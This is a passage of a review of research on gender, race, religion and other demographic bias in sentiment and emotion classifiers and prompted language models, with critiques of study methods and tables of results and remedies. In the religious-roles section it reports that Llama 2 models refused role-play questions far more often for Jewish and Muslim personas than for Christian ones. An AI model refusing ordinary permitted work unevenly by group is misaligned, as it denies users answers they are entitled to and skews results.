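|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Sentiment (higher is more positive) | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

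76% of the systems leaned towards one gender and 85% towards one race. Most systems gave sentences with Black names higher scores for all three negative emotions and lower scores for joy and sentiment. Sentiment scores alone would not show the pattern for gender. Most sentiment systems scored sentences about women as more positive, but the systems that gave those sentences higher anger scores outnumbered those that gave them lower ones.

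The competition defined each score as the tweet writer's state of mind. The writer is angry in "This woman made me feel angry", while the woman is angry in "This woman feels angry". The published results combine both kinds of sentence, so a higher anger score for sentences about women doesn't mean that a system treats women as angrier.

Among the systems that scored one group significantly higher than the other, the average gap was small, at under 0.03 for gender and at most about 0.01 for race. The largest gap between any two scores was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a consistent difference of under 3% of the scale would matter in practice, and that surely depends on the use. A gap of 0.02 could shift the average for a million posts but would rarely change how one customer is treated.

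The systems with no significant lean were not necessarily fairer. On the four emotions, their gender gaps averaged 0.04 to 0.05 in each direction, about twice those of the other systems. These gaps cancelled out because their direction was inconsistent. Most of these systems were also among the less accurate on real tweets.

The researchers conclude that bias was more widespread for race than for gender, but the two tests weren't equally sensitive. The race test averaged over twenty names, which removes much of the random variation between names and makes a small gap easier to detect, but the gender test had eleven times as many pairs. It is hard to know which difference had the larger effect on sensitivity.

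They also suggest that gender terms matter more in sentences without emotion words, because the significant gaps were larger there. But the four templates for those sentences gave only 44 comparisons per system, so only large gaps could be statistically significant. Across all systems, the average gaps in these sentences were almost the same as in the full set.

One of the 219 systems was a simple baseline that only counted words and learned only from the competition's tweets. It showed almost no racial gap, and the small gap it had was the reverse of the usual one, with higher anger, fear and sadness scores for white names. The usual racial pattern therefore probably came from other material the teams used, such as word lists or networks trained on other text.

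### Emotion classifiers built on pretrained networks

All of those systems predate BERT. In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 on tweets from the same competition. The study later appeared in a journal as *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models* (2024). Each classifier labelled sentences as anger, fear, joy or sadness. The test sentences came from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, BITS and CrowS-Pairs. The researchers edited the CrowS-Pairs sentences so that only the group differed within each pair.

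One classifier labelled "Men know how to drive" as joy and "Women know how to drive" as fear. A sentence about a woman who fell in love with a man's looks was labelled joy when the man was Christian and fear when he was Muslim. However, neither driving sentence expresses a clear emotion, and the classifiers had no neutral label. When none of the four labels fits well, a small difference in wording can easily change the result.

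When the gender or race in a sentence changed, the classifiers mostly kept the same label but gave it a different probability. The study calls this probability the intensity of the emotion, but it measures the classifier's confidence in its label, which can be high even when the emotion is mild. In BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, the average gap in probability between men and women was under 0.03 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 0.04 to 0.09 in CrowS-Pairs. Between Black and white people it was at most 0.06 in the first set and 0.05 to 0.12 in the second. The gaps may be smaller in the first set because explicit emotion words in its templates, such as "furious", reduce the effect of other words on the classifier.

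Religion changed the labels themselves. For each emotion, Kadan and colleagues divided the smaller of two groups' shares of labels by the larger, and counted a ratio below 0.8 as bias. All four networks fell below that line for at least one pair of religions, while only T5 did so for gender and only BERT for race. The ratios don't show which religion got more of a label, but each religion had 104 test sentences, so the counts can be worked out. For three of the networks, these whole numbers fit the published ratios:

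| Network | Sentences about | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Christians | 24 | 54 | 11 | 15 |
| BERT | Jews | 26 | 61 | 7 | 10 |
| BERT | Muslims | 26 | 63 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-2 | Christians | 15 | 68 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | Jews | 13 | 67 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-2 | Muslims | 9 | 77 | 11 | 7 |
| XLNet | Christians | 33 | 34 | 7 | 30 |
| XLNet | Jews | 38 | 34 | 7 | 25 |
| XLNet | Muslims | 40 | 42 | 6 | 16 |

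In all three networks, eight or nine more sentences got the label "fear" when they were about Muslims instead of Christians, and fewer got "sadness". This is the most consistent result in the table, but the ratios for fear are all at least 0.8 because fear was a common label for every religion. BERT's ratio for joy is 0.45, but it is based on few sentences, five about Muslims and eleven about Christians. GPT-2's ratio for joy is also well below 0.8, but GPT-2 labelled more sentences about Muslims as joyful than sentences about Christians.

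The result for fear may plausibly come from the text used to train such networks. Kadan and colleagues counted how often terms for each religion shared a sentence with emotion words in that text. Fear words made up 17% of the emotion words near terms for Muslims in Wikipedia and 36% in a sample of the web pages used to train GPT-2. For Christians, the figures were 10% and 17%. The link between training text and labels is less reliable for race. In the tweets used for fine-tuning, 52% of the emotion words near terms for Black people were about anger, against 23% for white people, but BERT labelled the same number of CrowS-Pairs sentences angry for each group. Judging by the percentages, there were also only 46 such cases for Black people in the tweets, too few to influence a network much.

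Kadan and colleagues match many of their results to stereotypes, including the stereotypes that Black people are angry and that white people fear crime. Almost any result would fit some stereotype, so a match found afterwards is weak evidence. Câmara and colleagues' regressions for BERT, for instance, showed the opposite of the "angry Black woman" stereotype.

### Language models in the role of a man or a woman

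These tests give a classifier a text and change who is in it. Much of the newer research instead has a language model imagine being someone and name what that person would feel. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both can produce a label such as "anger". When a classifier labels a text that mentions someone's sister, her gender is a detail, and the expectation that changing it shouldn't change the score applies fairly directly. When a model is told to answer as a woman, ignoring gender would arguably disobey the instruction. If its answers differ by gender, that shows what the model associates with women, but doesn't show that it would misread a text about a woman.

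Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues took 7,586 descriptions of events, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", from a survey of about 3,000 people in 37 countries. They prompted five models (GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion that person would feel. With three wordings for each role, this gave 227,580 answers, and the researchers kept 212,936 that were a single word.

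When answering as men, the models chose "anger" 13,173 times, compared with 7,042 times when answering as women. They also chose pride more often for men (3,275 against 1,392). For women, they more often chose sadness (10,635 against 6,886), fear (12,589 against 10,604) and joy (6,520 against 4,415). The differences were in the same direction for all five models but varied in size. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters chose anger five times as often for men as for women, while Mistral had the smallest differences.

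The prompts may have enlarged these gaps. One of the three wordings told the model that it was "critical" to stay true to the characteristics of the role, and gender was the only characteristic the role had. But this instruction doesn't explain why the models chose anger for men and sadness for women.

Each person in the survey had described an event that made them feel a particular emotion. To check the answers, the researchers had one Llama 2 model choose from the survey's seven emotions and compared its choices with the emotions people had reported.

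| Role | Emotion | Real cases the model recognised | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Anger | 93% | 51% |
| Woman | Anger | 49% | 81% |
| Man | Sadness | 88% | 85% |
| Woman | Sadness | 98% | 46% |

In the role of a woman, the model missed half of the events that had made people angry, and more than half of its "sadness" answers were wrong. In the role of a man, it labelled many events as anger that had caused another emotion. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes rather than experience. Survey participants gave an example of each emotion, so their answers can't show whether men are angry more often than women in daily life. They do show that the model often mislabelled particular events in line with the stereotype of angry men and sad women.

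### Religious roles

A follow-up, *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024), gave the same events to seven models in 19 roles. Eighteen roles were devout, practising or merely cultural members of six religious groups, and one was non-religious. The models gave about three million answers.

Some models often refused to answer, at rates that differed by religion. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 56% of the time when asked to answer as a Jewish person and 32% as a Muslim, compared with under 10% as a Christian or Hindu. The rates for Jews and Muslims fell to between 7% and 8% in the smaller Llama 3 model and to almost zero in the larger one. GPT-4o never refused. Counting only the emotions would have missed this difference and compared the religions on different sets of events, because the events that drew refusals would have been left out.

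Every model tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists. In the smallest Llama 2 model, compassion made up about half of the answers for Buddhists. Shame made up about 40% of that model's answers for devout and cultural Jews, compared with roughly 10% for Catholics, Protestants and Muslims. For Jewish people, the smaller Llama 3 model often answered "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining. GPT-4o showed only small differences between religions, apart from Buddhism.

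These answers are harder to call wrong than those about gender, because religions teach their followers to cultivate certain emotions. Compassion is central to Buddhism, but so are joy, love and equanimity, which the models rarely gave as answers. The answers for Hindus are better evidence of stereotyping. Llama 2 often gave "ahimsa", the principle of non-violence, which isn't an emotion, and Llama 3 gave "krodha", or wrath, which Hindu teaching discourages. If the models reflected Hindu teaching, their answers would not change so much between versions. The original survey recorded people's religion as well as their gender, so comparing the models' answers with real ones could help show whether they are stereotypes.

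### How different people would read the same scene

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* varies who interprets a situation rather than who experiences it. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word. Llama 405B then completed sentences such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". When the prompt named no group, Llama gave the exact word 15.2% of the time and a word in the correct broad category, out of six, 87.1% of the time.

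Naming a group often led the model to answer with one emotion where the scenarios described several. In the role of a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenarios. As an Asian person, it tended to read anger, fear and sadness as shame, and in Black roles it often read sadness as anger. As a Hindu, it read negative emotions as guilt. Two other generations of Llama each stereotyped Hindus differently, but the scenarios and prompts also differed.

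The researchers then asked 60 people to label one scenario for each of the 135 words. Black participants, like the model in Black roles, were more likely to read fear as anger, and women were more likely to read anger as fear. These differences were larger than the model's. They are the best evidence that a model's answers in a role may partly reflect how people differ, but they come from only 16 Black participants and 28 women. Only two participants were Asian, and the study has no comparison for disabled people, so no human data here supports the model's answers about shame and frustration.

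### Reactions to news headlines

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026), the newest study of this kind, tested small models from current families: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each model reacted to 300 true and 300 false headlines as twelve different people, such as a 25-year-old Black man or a 60-year-old white woman. The models saw each headline with and without a label giving the fact-checkers' verdict.

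The models rated six emotions separately, each on a three-step scale such as calm, neutral or angry. To remove answers that depended on the order of the options, the researchers put the three options in every possible order and kept a rating only if the model gave the same answer in at least four of the six orders.

Ratings for Black and white roles differed significantly in 84 comparisons across models, emotions and types of headline, and the Black role got the more negative ratings in 82 of them. For true headlines, the median odds ratio was 0.68 without a label and 0.61 with one. A ratio of 0.61 means that if a white role had a 50% chance of a rating above a given step, a Black role would have a chance of about 38%. Some gaps in anger were much larger. For headlines labelled false, the odds of a calmer rating for Black roles were 0.14 times those for white roles in GPT-5.4 mini and 0.09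 times in Nemotron.

The models seem to associate Black people with negative feelings in general, not only when headlines concern racism or policing, which might well trouble a Black reader more. When AlDahoul and colleagues set aside the 42 headlines about race, immigration or policing, the median gap on the other 558 was almost the same (0.59, against 0.61 for the 42). No real readers rated the headlines, so the study can't show how accurate the ratings are.

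Tests that allow only one label can hide some of the emotions a model attributes to women. GPT-5.4 mini rated women as angrier, more fearful and less happy than men about unlabelled false headlines. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, models could give only one emotion per answer, so a model that labelled a woman sad could not also label her angry. The two studies used different models and texts, but the difference in format alone could produce much of the contrast between their results.

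### Judging how someone else feels

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues swapped the gender in 1,000 short descriptions of people in photographs and asked six models to pick each person's likely emotions from a list of 26. The models included GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3.

Three of the six models showed no significant difference between men and women for any emotion. The other three showed four differences in total: doubt in GPT-4o mini, pleasure in Mistral, and anticipation and sensitivity in Llama 3.3. None involved anger or sadness. The researchers treat these differences as signs of bias, but they ran 155 tests, and chance would produce about eight p-values below 0.05.

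The test was not very sensitive, because it compared only the total number of times each label appeared for men and for women. If a swap added "anger" to one woman's description and removed it from another's, the total would stay the same. A paired test would have caught such changes. Even so, a bias as large as the one in *Angry Men, Sad Women* would probably have shown up. A model that strongly associates men with anger when given a male persona may still label the emotions of a man in a text mostly by what he is doing.

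Herbert and colleagues also tried five remedies on Mistral:

| Method | Emotions with a significant gender gap | Labels per description of a man |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 2.9 |
| An instruction to disregard gender bias | 1 | 3.1 |
| Two examples with different genders and identical labels | 5 | 5.1 |
| An instruction to explain the reasoning first | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning on descriptions with the gender swapped or removed | 0 | 20.8 |
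| The same, after training the model not to guess gender from emotion | 0 | 20.1 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can reduce the bias while prompting doesn't. But the fine-tuned models assigned about 20 of the 26 available labels to each description, and never assigned "anger". A model that assigns nearly every emotion to nearly everyone will treat men and women alike, even if many of the labels are wrong. To show that fine-tuning works, the researchers would also have to measure whether the labels were still correct. They could have done this because people had already labelled the original photographs.

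## Where the bias enters and what reduces it

A gap in a classifier's scores between groups can come from its pretraining text, its labelled examples, a word list, or training data in another language. If a group often appears near unpleasant words in the training text, the classifier may have learned the association there, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it. Changing one of these sources, keeping the others fixed, and measuring the gap again gives better evidence.

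### Pretraining text, labelled examples and word lists

Word lists are the easiest stage to check, because anyone can look up an entry such as TextBlob's for "blind".

Pretraining text is far too large to inspect in this way, and it is unbalanced. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men, and a count showing that "he" and "him" appeared five and a half times as often as "she" and "her" in the training text of Google's PaLM language model. Imbalance alone doesn't make an association negative. Kadan and colleagues' counts of fear words near terms for Muslims come closer to explaining negative associations, but they show only a correlation.

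There is stronger evidence that bias enters through labelled examples. Díaz and colleagues nearly removed a simple model's age gap by leaving tweets that contained "old" or "young" out of its training data. In toxicity data, "gay" is relatively common in comments that people have labelled toxic. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on such data in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

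Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral for an emotion task on 200 labelled descriptions of women and another on 200 labelled descriptions of men, then gave both copies the same 1,000 descriptions with the gender removed. The copy trained on women assigned "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20 for the other copy. The copy trained on men assigned "disquietment" 188 times, compared with 76. The training examples must have caused these differences, but the two sets came from different photographs, so the women and men in them may have been doing different things.

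Labellers are also a plausible source of bias, since Smirnov and colleagues found that people misread men's emotions more often than women's. To test whether such errors produce a score gap, researchers could have two groups label the same texts, train a classifier on each set of labels, and compare the results.

### Pretrained networks and word counts in four languages

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) found that pretrained networks were less biased than simpler models, despite being trained on much more text. They worked with native speakers to adapt Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish, and kept English for comparison. Each language had between 2,880 and 4,928 counterfactual pairs for gender, and all except Chinese also had between 2,004 and 6,360 pairs for race or immigration.

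For each language, the researchers trained classifiers on Amazon reviews with one to five stars. One classifier only counted words and had no pretraining. Another was a fine-tuned BERT, and a third used a distilled BERT, a smaller network trained to imitate the full one. Their aggregate measure of bias is:

(1/N) × Σᵢ [R(sᵢ, a) − R(sᵢ, b)], summed over all N pairs

R is the predicted score, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Version a of each sentence mentions a man or someone from the majority, and version b mentions a woman or someone from a minority. The result can range from −4 to 4, and a positive value means lower scores for women or minorities. A value of 0.12 could mean that the score dropped by one step in 12 of every 100 pairs, or from very positive to very negative in 3 of every 100.

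The classifiers that counted words were the most biased in every language, for both gender and race. The gender bias was often against men. Models in the other four languages tended to be more biased than those in English.

Because positive and negative gaps can cancel out, the researchers also tabulated how the score changed within each pair. When a sentence mentioned a minority, the German word-count model's score often changed from very positive to very negative, and the Japanese model's often changed from neutral to very negative. BERT's changes were smaller and more varied.

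The word-count models were also much less accurate, as their F1 scores show:

| Language | Word counts | BERT | Distilled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.61 | – |
| English | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Pretraining can reduce the overall gap even if it also adds some prejudice, probably partly because an identity term is less likely to change the label when a classifier reliably recognises "irritating" as negative. Word-count models are not always biased either, since the simple baseline in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study showed almost no racial gap.

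Another weakness of the race tests in German and Japanese is that they usually compare a named minority with a person whose group isn't named, for example "the Turk" with "him". Some of the gap may come from naming any group at all, as it may have in Hutchinson and colleagues' test of disability phrases.

### When training on several languages made bias worse

Many languages have few labelled reviews. Developers often get around this by taking a network pretrained on many languages, fine-tuning it on English reviews, and using it directly in the target language. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, compared three kinds of classifier to see what this does to bias:

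| Classifier | Pretraining text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single-language | target language | target language |
| Mixed | many languages | target language |
| Cross-lingual | many languages | English |

If the mixed classifier is more biased than the single-language one, the multilingual pretraining is the likely cause of the added bias. If the cross-lingual classifier is more biased than the mixed one, the likely cause is the English reviews.

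Cross-lingual classifiers were usually more biased than single-language ones, although they were trained on over two million labelled reviews instead of 200,000. Multilingual pretraining caused most of the change in gender bias, except in Chinese, where the English reviews caused most of it. Multilingual pretraining also greatly increased racial bias in German, where the mixed classifier often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible score. In Spanish, the English reviews increased bias against immigrants. Racial bias hardly changed in Japanese or English.

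The paper states that cross-lingual models had equal or greater bias throughout, but in its own results for Spanish and German, the single-language models had more gender bias than the multilingual ones. The researchers had predicted this because both languages mark gender in their grammar, and mixing in other languages should weaken that signal. Five languages are too few to confirm the explanation.

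The experiment also does not show how much of the extra bias comes from poor understanding of the target language. The cross-lingual classifier's F1 of 0.69 was measured on English reviews, and a model that processes Japanese poorly could change its label for almost any reason. The multilingual networks also used a learning rate 100 times higher, so the single-language and mixed classifiers differed in more than their pretraining text.

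Distilled networks were often less biased than the full-size ones and lost only about one F1 point on average. Distillation reduced racial bias in the cross-lingual classifiers but increased gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese, so a developer would have to test the smaller network before relying on it.

### Why bias inside a network is a poor guide

Intrinsic measures are an attempt to test a pretrained network once instead of testing every classifier built on it, for example by checking how closely the network associates a group with unpleasant words. Extrinsic measures use the output of a finished system. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared the two in 19 networks, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to see whether networks with larger differences between groups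 on one type of measure also had larger differences on the other.

The paper's main comparison has 24 correlations between bias measured inside a network (intrinsic bias) and bias in its output, ranging from −0.58 to 0.73. More than half are negative, meaning that in those cases networks that looked more biased inside tended to produce less biased output. One intrinsic measure of racial bias correlated at 0.73 with bias in a hate speech task but at −0.37 with bias in a toxicity task.

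The comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With 19 networks, a correlation has to be about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and some comparisons used only 12 networks, where it has to be about 0.58. The tasks also didn't include a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, and the only sentiment measure scored text that the networks had written. The study is therefore a good reason not to rely on intrinsic measures, but it doesn't show that pretraining has no effect on a classifier.

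The measures match poorly partly because they often concern different things. When Cao and colleagues replaced the list of unpleasant words with toxic ones, the correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. Intrinsic measures are also inconsistent with one another. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of these measures, found that many give incompatible results when testers change the templates or the way they represent words. Fine-tuning probably also contributes to the poor match, since it can add associations from the labelled examples or weaken those from pretraining.

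Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, consider a different outcome, a system's accuracy for different groups of writers. They imagine a population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners in which southerners use "northern" as a negative word and northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier trained on their texts learns that "northern" is negative.

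Removing an association can close a score gap without making the classifier more accurate for the group the change was meant to help. Suppose each text is a single word, and a quarter of southerners' texts are "northern". If a developer removes the negative association of that word, the classifier could misread up to a quarter of what southerners write. It would be no more accurate for northerners, though they might still benefit when other people mention them.

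Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 networks, comparing how strongly each linked occupations to "he" or "she" with how well it predicted the words that men and women chose to fill a gap in a sentence. They conclude that the two are uncorrelated, but they report only whether each correlation is positive or negative. When the correlations are calculated from their published scores, ignoring the direction of the association, five of the six lie between about −0.15 and 0.2, and the other is about 0.61. With so few networks and six comparisons, the higher correlation could be due to chance, but it makes it less certain that the two measures are independent.

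### Adding counterfactual copies to the training data

The most direct remedy is to change the examples a classifier learns from. A program copies training sentences and swaps the identity terms, as in a substitution test, but keeps the original labels. If "My old neighbour was rude" is labelled negative, so is the copy with "young". Both groups then appear with the same label, so the identity term becomes less useful for predicting it.

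Replacing one demographic group with another in a text is hard to automate well. In "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", a rule-based program changed "her" to "him" instead of "his". Qian and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rewrite 98,583 pieces of text, then trained a network to do the same. Given a text, a word and a target group, the network rewrites the word and everything that depends on it. The network covers only gender, race and age, and 70% of the human rewrites concern gender.

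The researchers used this program on pretraining text, on labelled examples, or on both. The rewritten texts replaced the originals, so the amount of data stayed the same. To measure bias, they ran the program on the test sentences and counted how often this flipped the label. Across five tasks, rewriting the labelled examples cut label flips from an average of 4.3% to 3.5%. Average performance fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the network.

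The results for the sentiment task, which used film reviews, are less encouraging:

| Pretraining text | Flips, original examples | Flips, rewritten examples | Accuracy, original examples | Accuracy, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 GB | 1.02% | 3.06% | 93.92% | 93.58% |
| Rewritten, 16 GB | 2.04% | 1.02% | 92.66% | 92.20% |
| Original, 160 GB | 2.55% | 1.02% | 93.50% | 93.50% |
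| Rewritten, 160 GB | 1.02% | 0.51% | 94.61% | 94.95% |

Rewriting the labelled examples helped three of the four networks and made the fourth worse. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 196 sentences, which would mean 13 flipped predictions in total with the original examples and 11 with the rewritten ones. That difference is too small to be real evidence of an improvement in sentiment classification. The loss of accuracy was at least small.

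### Penalising score gaps and masking identity terms

Instead of hoping that a classifier will learn to ignore identity terms from extra examples, developers can penalise it for reacting to them. Garg and colleagues did this by adding a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

J + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|, summed over the training texts x

J is the usual measure of error, x′ is a copy of the text with different identity terms, and g is the raw score before the classifier turns it into a probability. In each step, the classifier scores both versions, and training adjusts it to reduce both its error and the gap between the two raw scores. A larger λ puts more weight on the gap.

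Masking is a simpler method in which a program replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder before the classifier reads the text. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become the same sentence, so they must get the same score.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods with counterfactual copies on a toxicity classifier trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back 12 others. These are the average gaps for short non-toxic comments from another forum:

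| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-back terms |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Counterfactual copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |

Counterfactual copies did little to reduce the gap here, and on non-toxic template sentences they increased it from 0.180 to 0.226. The stronger penalty and masking almost eliminated the gap for the training terms.

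Overall accuracy hardly changed. Each classifier correctly ranked between 96.2% and 96.4% of pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments, but this figure includes comments that mention no group. On comments with identity terms, the methods that closed the gap missed more real abuse. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed.

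Some of these errors were unavoidable. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a classifier that has to score them equally will get one wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 missed comments were of this kind, which leaves two-thirds unexplained. The team also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where such cases should be rarer. The gap for toxic comments nearly vanished even without the penalty, because the network had learned to treat the identity terms as near-synonyms in both kinds of comment.

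The methods could work the same way for sentiment, but the size of the effects may differ. Garg and colleagues warn that sentiment has no equally clear rule for finding sentences in which the group matters.

### New identity terms

Masking reduced the gap to zero for terms on the list and by only 0.001 for the others, so a test that used only the listed terms would have found no gap. Masking can also widen the gap between a listed term and an unlisted one. "Jewish" was on the list and "Christian" was not. The original classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" a score of 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04. With masking, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16, so the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.45.

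The strongest penalty did better on the held-back terms but removed only about a sixth of their gap. Commercial services may have the same problem, since the word "demisexual" still affected the output of Google's service in Ungless and colleagues' test.

Longer lists of identity terms should help. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) used word embeddings to find more pairs of identity terms before changing the training data, and they report smaller gaps on two classification tasks. But no list can include every name, new word or indirect description.

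A remedy's training data can also resemble the test data in less obvious ways. Qian and colleagues used the same program to rewrite both, so a classifier may have learned to handle patterns specific to that program. A stricter test would use terms, templates and rewriting methods not used in training.

### Remedies for prompted language models

Users of a prompted language model usually can't retrain it, but they can change the text they give it. In Elbouanani and colleagues' test, replacing politicians' names with fictional ones that matched each politician's gender, age and country of origin reduced political bias. It also slightly improved accuracy in most cases.

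Replacing names in this way masks who the person is and keeps the sentence natural, but it hides only their identity. The models still gave women's names slightly more positive labels than men's, and gave Russian and non-Western names less positive ones. Removing those differences would mean giving everyone the same name, which would make texts about several people hard to follow. Using a larger model is not a solution either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models had stronger political biases than the smaller versions.

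Instructing a model to avoid bias is less dependable. Telling Mistral to disregard gender bias did not help in Herbert and colleagues' emotion test. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested several instructions on decision and summary tasks, with mixed results. The best one combined rules, a role and step-by-step guidance, and reduced the largest gap between groups by 27% on average.

Retraining can have larger effects, at least on tests of stereotypes and decisions. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) fine-tuned three small models and found the largest improvements for age, profession and disability. But in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026), disability was among the hardest categories for a method that checks and corrects text while a model writes it. Progress on one attribute or with one method is therefore weak evidence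 about others.

Ordinary retraining can also increase bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for helpful answers made it more biased on tests that vary the person described. A classifier prompt that passed a bias test on one version of a model would need retesting after an update, even one that changed nothing related to fairness.

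## Whether test results hold for real text

Masking, penalties and counterfactual copies are all meant to make a classifier give the same score when only the person mentioned changes. But a classifier that does this can still misclassify one group's posts more often than another's, because groups differ in how they write.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, tested a model that counts words to guess someone's occupation from an online biography. They set the model's weights for gender words, such as "she", to zero. Swapping those words then could not change the output, so the swap test showed no gap for any of the 28 occupations. For most occupations, however, the model still classified different shares of women's and men's biographies correctly, because the biographies also differed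 in other words.

This experiment compares groups of people described in the text, not groups of writers, but differences in writing style between groups of writers could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks for the task. For nearly every occupation, the swap test showed a smaller gap than the error rates did, and for a few, such as DJ and pastor, it pointed to a bias in the opposite direction. Training BERT on counterfactual copies did little to reduce the difference in errors.

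Garg and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they proposed their swap measure, which they expected to reveal only some of a classifier's problems. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from text generation. It compared short, artificial tests of gender bias with realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories, and found no correspondence between the results. It tested only seven models, though, so only a correlation of about 0.75 or more would have been statistically significant.

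### Labels from authors and from other people

Counting errors requires a correct label for each text. In most collections, the labels come from readers who don't know the author. If those readers and the classifier both mistake a man's sad post for a neutral one, the classifier's error counts as a correct answer.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well third parties' emotion labels for social media posts match the writers' own. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their posts and labelled the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three people of the same age group, gender and race as the writer then labelled each post, as did three people who differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The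 table compares each group's majority labels with the writers' labels.

| Labels from | Share of authors' labels found | Share of chosen labels that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The models did best because they found more of the emotions, but they still missed half. Many of the worst results were for posts with few clues. One writer used a smiley face when introducing a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, and a reader could hardly have guessed all three. The writers' labels weren't perfect either, since some chose "neutral" for posts that contained clearly emotional language.

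Li and colleagues then added the age, gender and race of each post's writer to the models' prompts. F1 improved by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.0095), but the median stayed at 0.4, so the information made almost no practical difference. The study had too few posts to show whether the models misread some groups more than others.

### Posts by men and women

Smirnov and colleagues had enough posts to compare groups. Their data came from TalkLife, where users tag each post with a mood. From 6.6 million posts written between 2011 and 2019, they selected those that were tagged with one of 16 moods, were a suitable length and came from users who had given their gender as male or female. This left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users.

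Before the analysis, the researchers registered their methods and two opposing hypotheses. Classifiers might make more errors on women's posts, because training data often under-represent women, or on men's posts, because women tend to express emotions more openly. They tested 18 classifiers on 23 classes (the 16 moods, five broader emotions and two sentiments), which gives 414 combinations. The registered plan did not include the nine language models, which account for half of the combinations.

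To compare classifiers with different labels, the researchers converted every output to positive, neutral or negative. They counted two kinds of error:

- **Valence error:** the classifier confuses positive and negative. This is the share of wrong labels among the posts it labels as one or the other.
- **Salience error:** the classifier labels an emotional post neutral. This is the share of neutral labels among posts that it labels either neutral or correctly.

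In the registered half of the study, men's posts had significantly more valence errors than women's in 176 of 207 combinations, including all 18 for overall sentiment, and women's posts had significantly more in none. The language models also made more valence and salience errors on men's posts. The gap was wider for salience errors, so classifiers missed men's emotions more than they reversed them.

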